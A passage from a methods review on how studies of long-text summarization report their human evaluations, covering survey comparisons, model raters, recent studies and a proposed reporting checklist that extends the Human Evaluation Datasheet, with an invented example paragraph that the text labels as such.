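The number of human evaluations grew by half from 2024 to 2025, while the number of papers on long text more than doubled. These counts are approximate, because 72 of the 356 papers that people checked did not belong in the sample.

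Model raters may have taken over some of this work. Half of the 284 papers used them alongside people, and a fifth of those had models rate qualities that no person had rated. Mei and colleagues also describe a rise in papers where people and models rate the same qualities, which lets researchers test the model raters. At one annual conference, though, the share of such papers rose from 4 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2024, then fell to 12 percent in 2025. Papers that used human ratings to test models weren't noticeably better documented than the rest.

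### Why the two surveys can't show a trend

The share of papers reporting agreement was 27 percent (12 of 44) in Krishna and colleagues' survey and 46 percent in Mei and colleagues' newer one, but this difference may not mean that reporting improved, because the surveys cover different kinds of research. All of Krishna and colleagues' papers were about summarization, compared with 26 of the 284 in the newer survey. Krishna and colleagues also included preprints and papers from machine learning venues, while Mei and colleagues used only papers from language processing conferences and coded them leniently.

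The 284 papers provide no figure comparable to the 73 percent of papers without human evaluation of long summaries, because Mei and colleagues selected only papers with human evaluation. They calculated their yearly shares from the larger set of conference papers, most of which aren't about summarization.

Among papers with several raters, 36 percent reported inter-rater agreement in the older survey and 51 percent in the newer one. The older figure comes from only 33 papers, which adds to the uncertainty. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 53 percent.

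*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of a trend because it applies the same criteria to every year. The study used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details about 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. Each task was scored on the share of applicable details reported, so a study with one rater wasn't penalized for omitting agreement between raters. Reporting improved over the period but remained uneven. Papers often described recruitment and the raters' expertise but left out training, payment and agreement, especially when people were evaluating models. The model's answers agreed with a set of carefully checked answers at an alpha of 0.61, about the same as the 0.59 between people, so the overall trend is more reliable than the details for any one paper.

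### Recent studies and the advice

Some newer studies follow part of the advice. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, two people judged each sentence after training and a quiz on difficult cases. Finding evidence took them the most time, so the researchers added a tool that highlights likely passages. This fits Krishna and colleagues' advice only if raters also read beyond the highlights. Liu and colleagues hid which system had written each summary and shuffled the order, but still had raters score each summary as a whole.

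*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) shows that judging summaries in small units doesn't help if raters see too little of the source. Two raters checked single facts from meeting summaries against transcripts, but the researchers had cut the long transcripts short. The raters had to mark a fact as unsupported if it concerned something after the cut, so a summary could lose points for correctly reporting a decision made at the end of a meeting. The instructions mention the cut, so readers can allow for it when interpreting the scores.

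### A reporting list for long sources

The most detailed general checklist is the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form researchers can fill in before a study to register its design, or afterwards to document it. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the current version, which covers the systems, the sample, the raters, the working conditions, each quality rated, and ethics. It has separate questions about agreement between raters and about each rater's consistency with their own ratings. Belz and Thomson acknowledge that completing the form takes effort, especially the first time.

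The form has questions about whether raters had a time limit and what information they saw while rating, but not about how much of the source they read, whether they already knew it, or what share of a summary's units they judged. These omissions matter far more for a novel than for a short text. The following list adds them. "Inferred" marks items that follow from the evidence on long sources but don't appear as questions in the datasheet or in Mei and colleagues' criteria.

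| What to report | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|
| Length of the sources and summaries | Inferred |
| Whether raters had the whole source, a part or a condensed version | Belz and Thomson, who ask what raters see |
| How much raters read before judging, and how the researchers know | Inferred |
| Time allowed | Belz and Thomson |
| Time spent on reading and on judging, separately | Inferred |
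| Whether raters already knew the source, and how long ago they read it | Inferred |
| Type of unit, how researchers made the units, and how many there are per summary | Inferred |
| Share of units judged, and whether all raters judged the same ones | Inferred |
| Hints or model suggestions, and whether raters judged first without them | First part Belz and Thomson; second part inferred |
| Number of raters, recruitment, training and payment | Belz and Thomson |
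| Agreement | Belz and Thomson; Mei and colleagues |
| Share of units accepted | Inferred |
| How the researchers resolved disagreements | Mei and colleagues |
| How many rejections someone rechecked and overturned | Inferred, from *STORYSUMM* |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | Belz and Thomson; Mei and colleagues |
| Where to find the raw verdicts and reasons | Krishna and colleagues for raw ratings; reasons inferred |

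Researchers cannot easily verify how much of a source a rater has read. They can report what they told raters to do, how long the source was open, and how raters did on a short quiz about minor scenes. None of these proves that a rater read every page, but an instruction alone is the weakest evidence.

Mei and colleagues argue that the essential details fit into a short passage. For a study of stories, the items specific to long sources might look like this invented example:

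Three freelancers read each of the 50 stories in full (average 5,200 words). None had read the stories before, and they had no time limit. Reading took a median of 27 minutes. Each rater then judged a separate random half of the clauses in three summaries, about 12 of 24 per summary, using keyword search but no hints. Raters accepted 90 percent of the clauses. When two raters judged the same clause, they agreed 91 percent of the time (kappa 0.50). A fourth reader rechecked every rejection and overturned 14 percent.

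This paragraph implies that about 3 of the 24 clauses in a typical summary went unchecked. The scores could still help compare systems, but they couldn't show that any one summary is correct.
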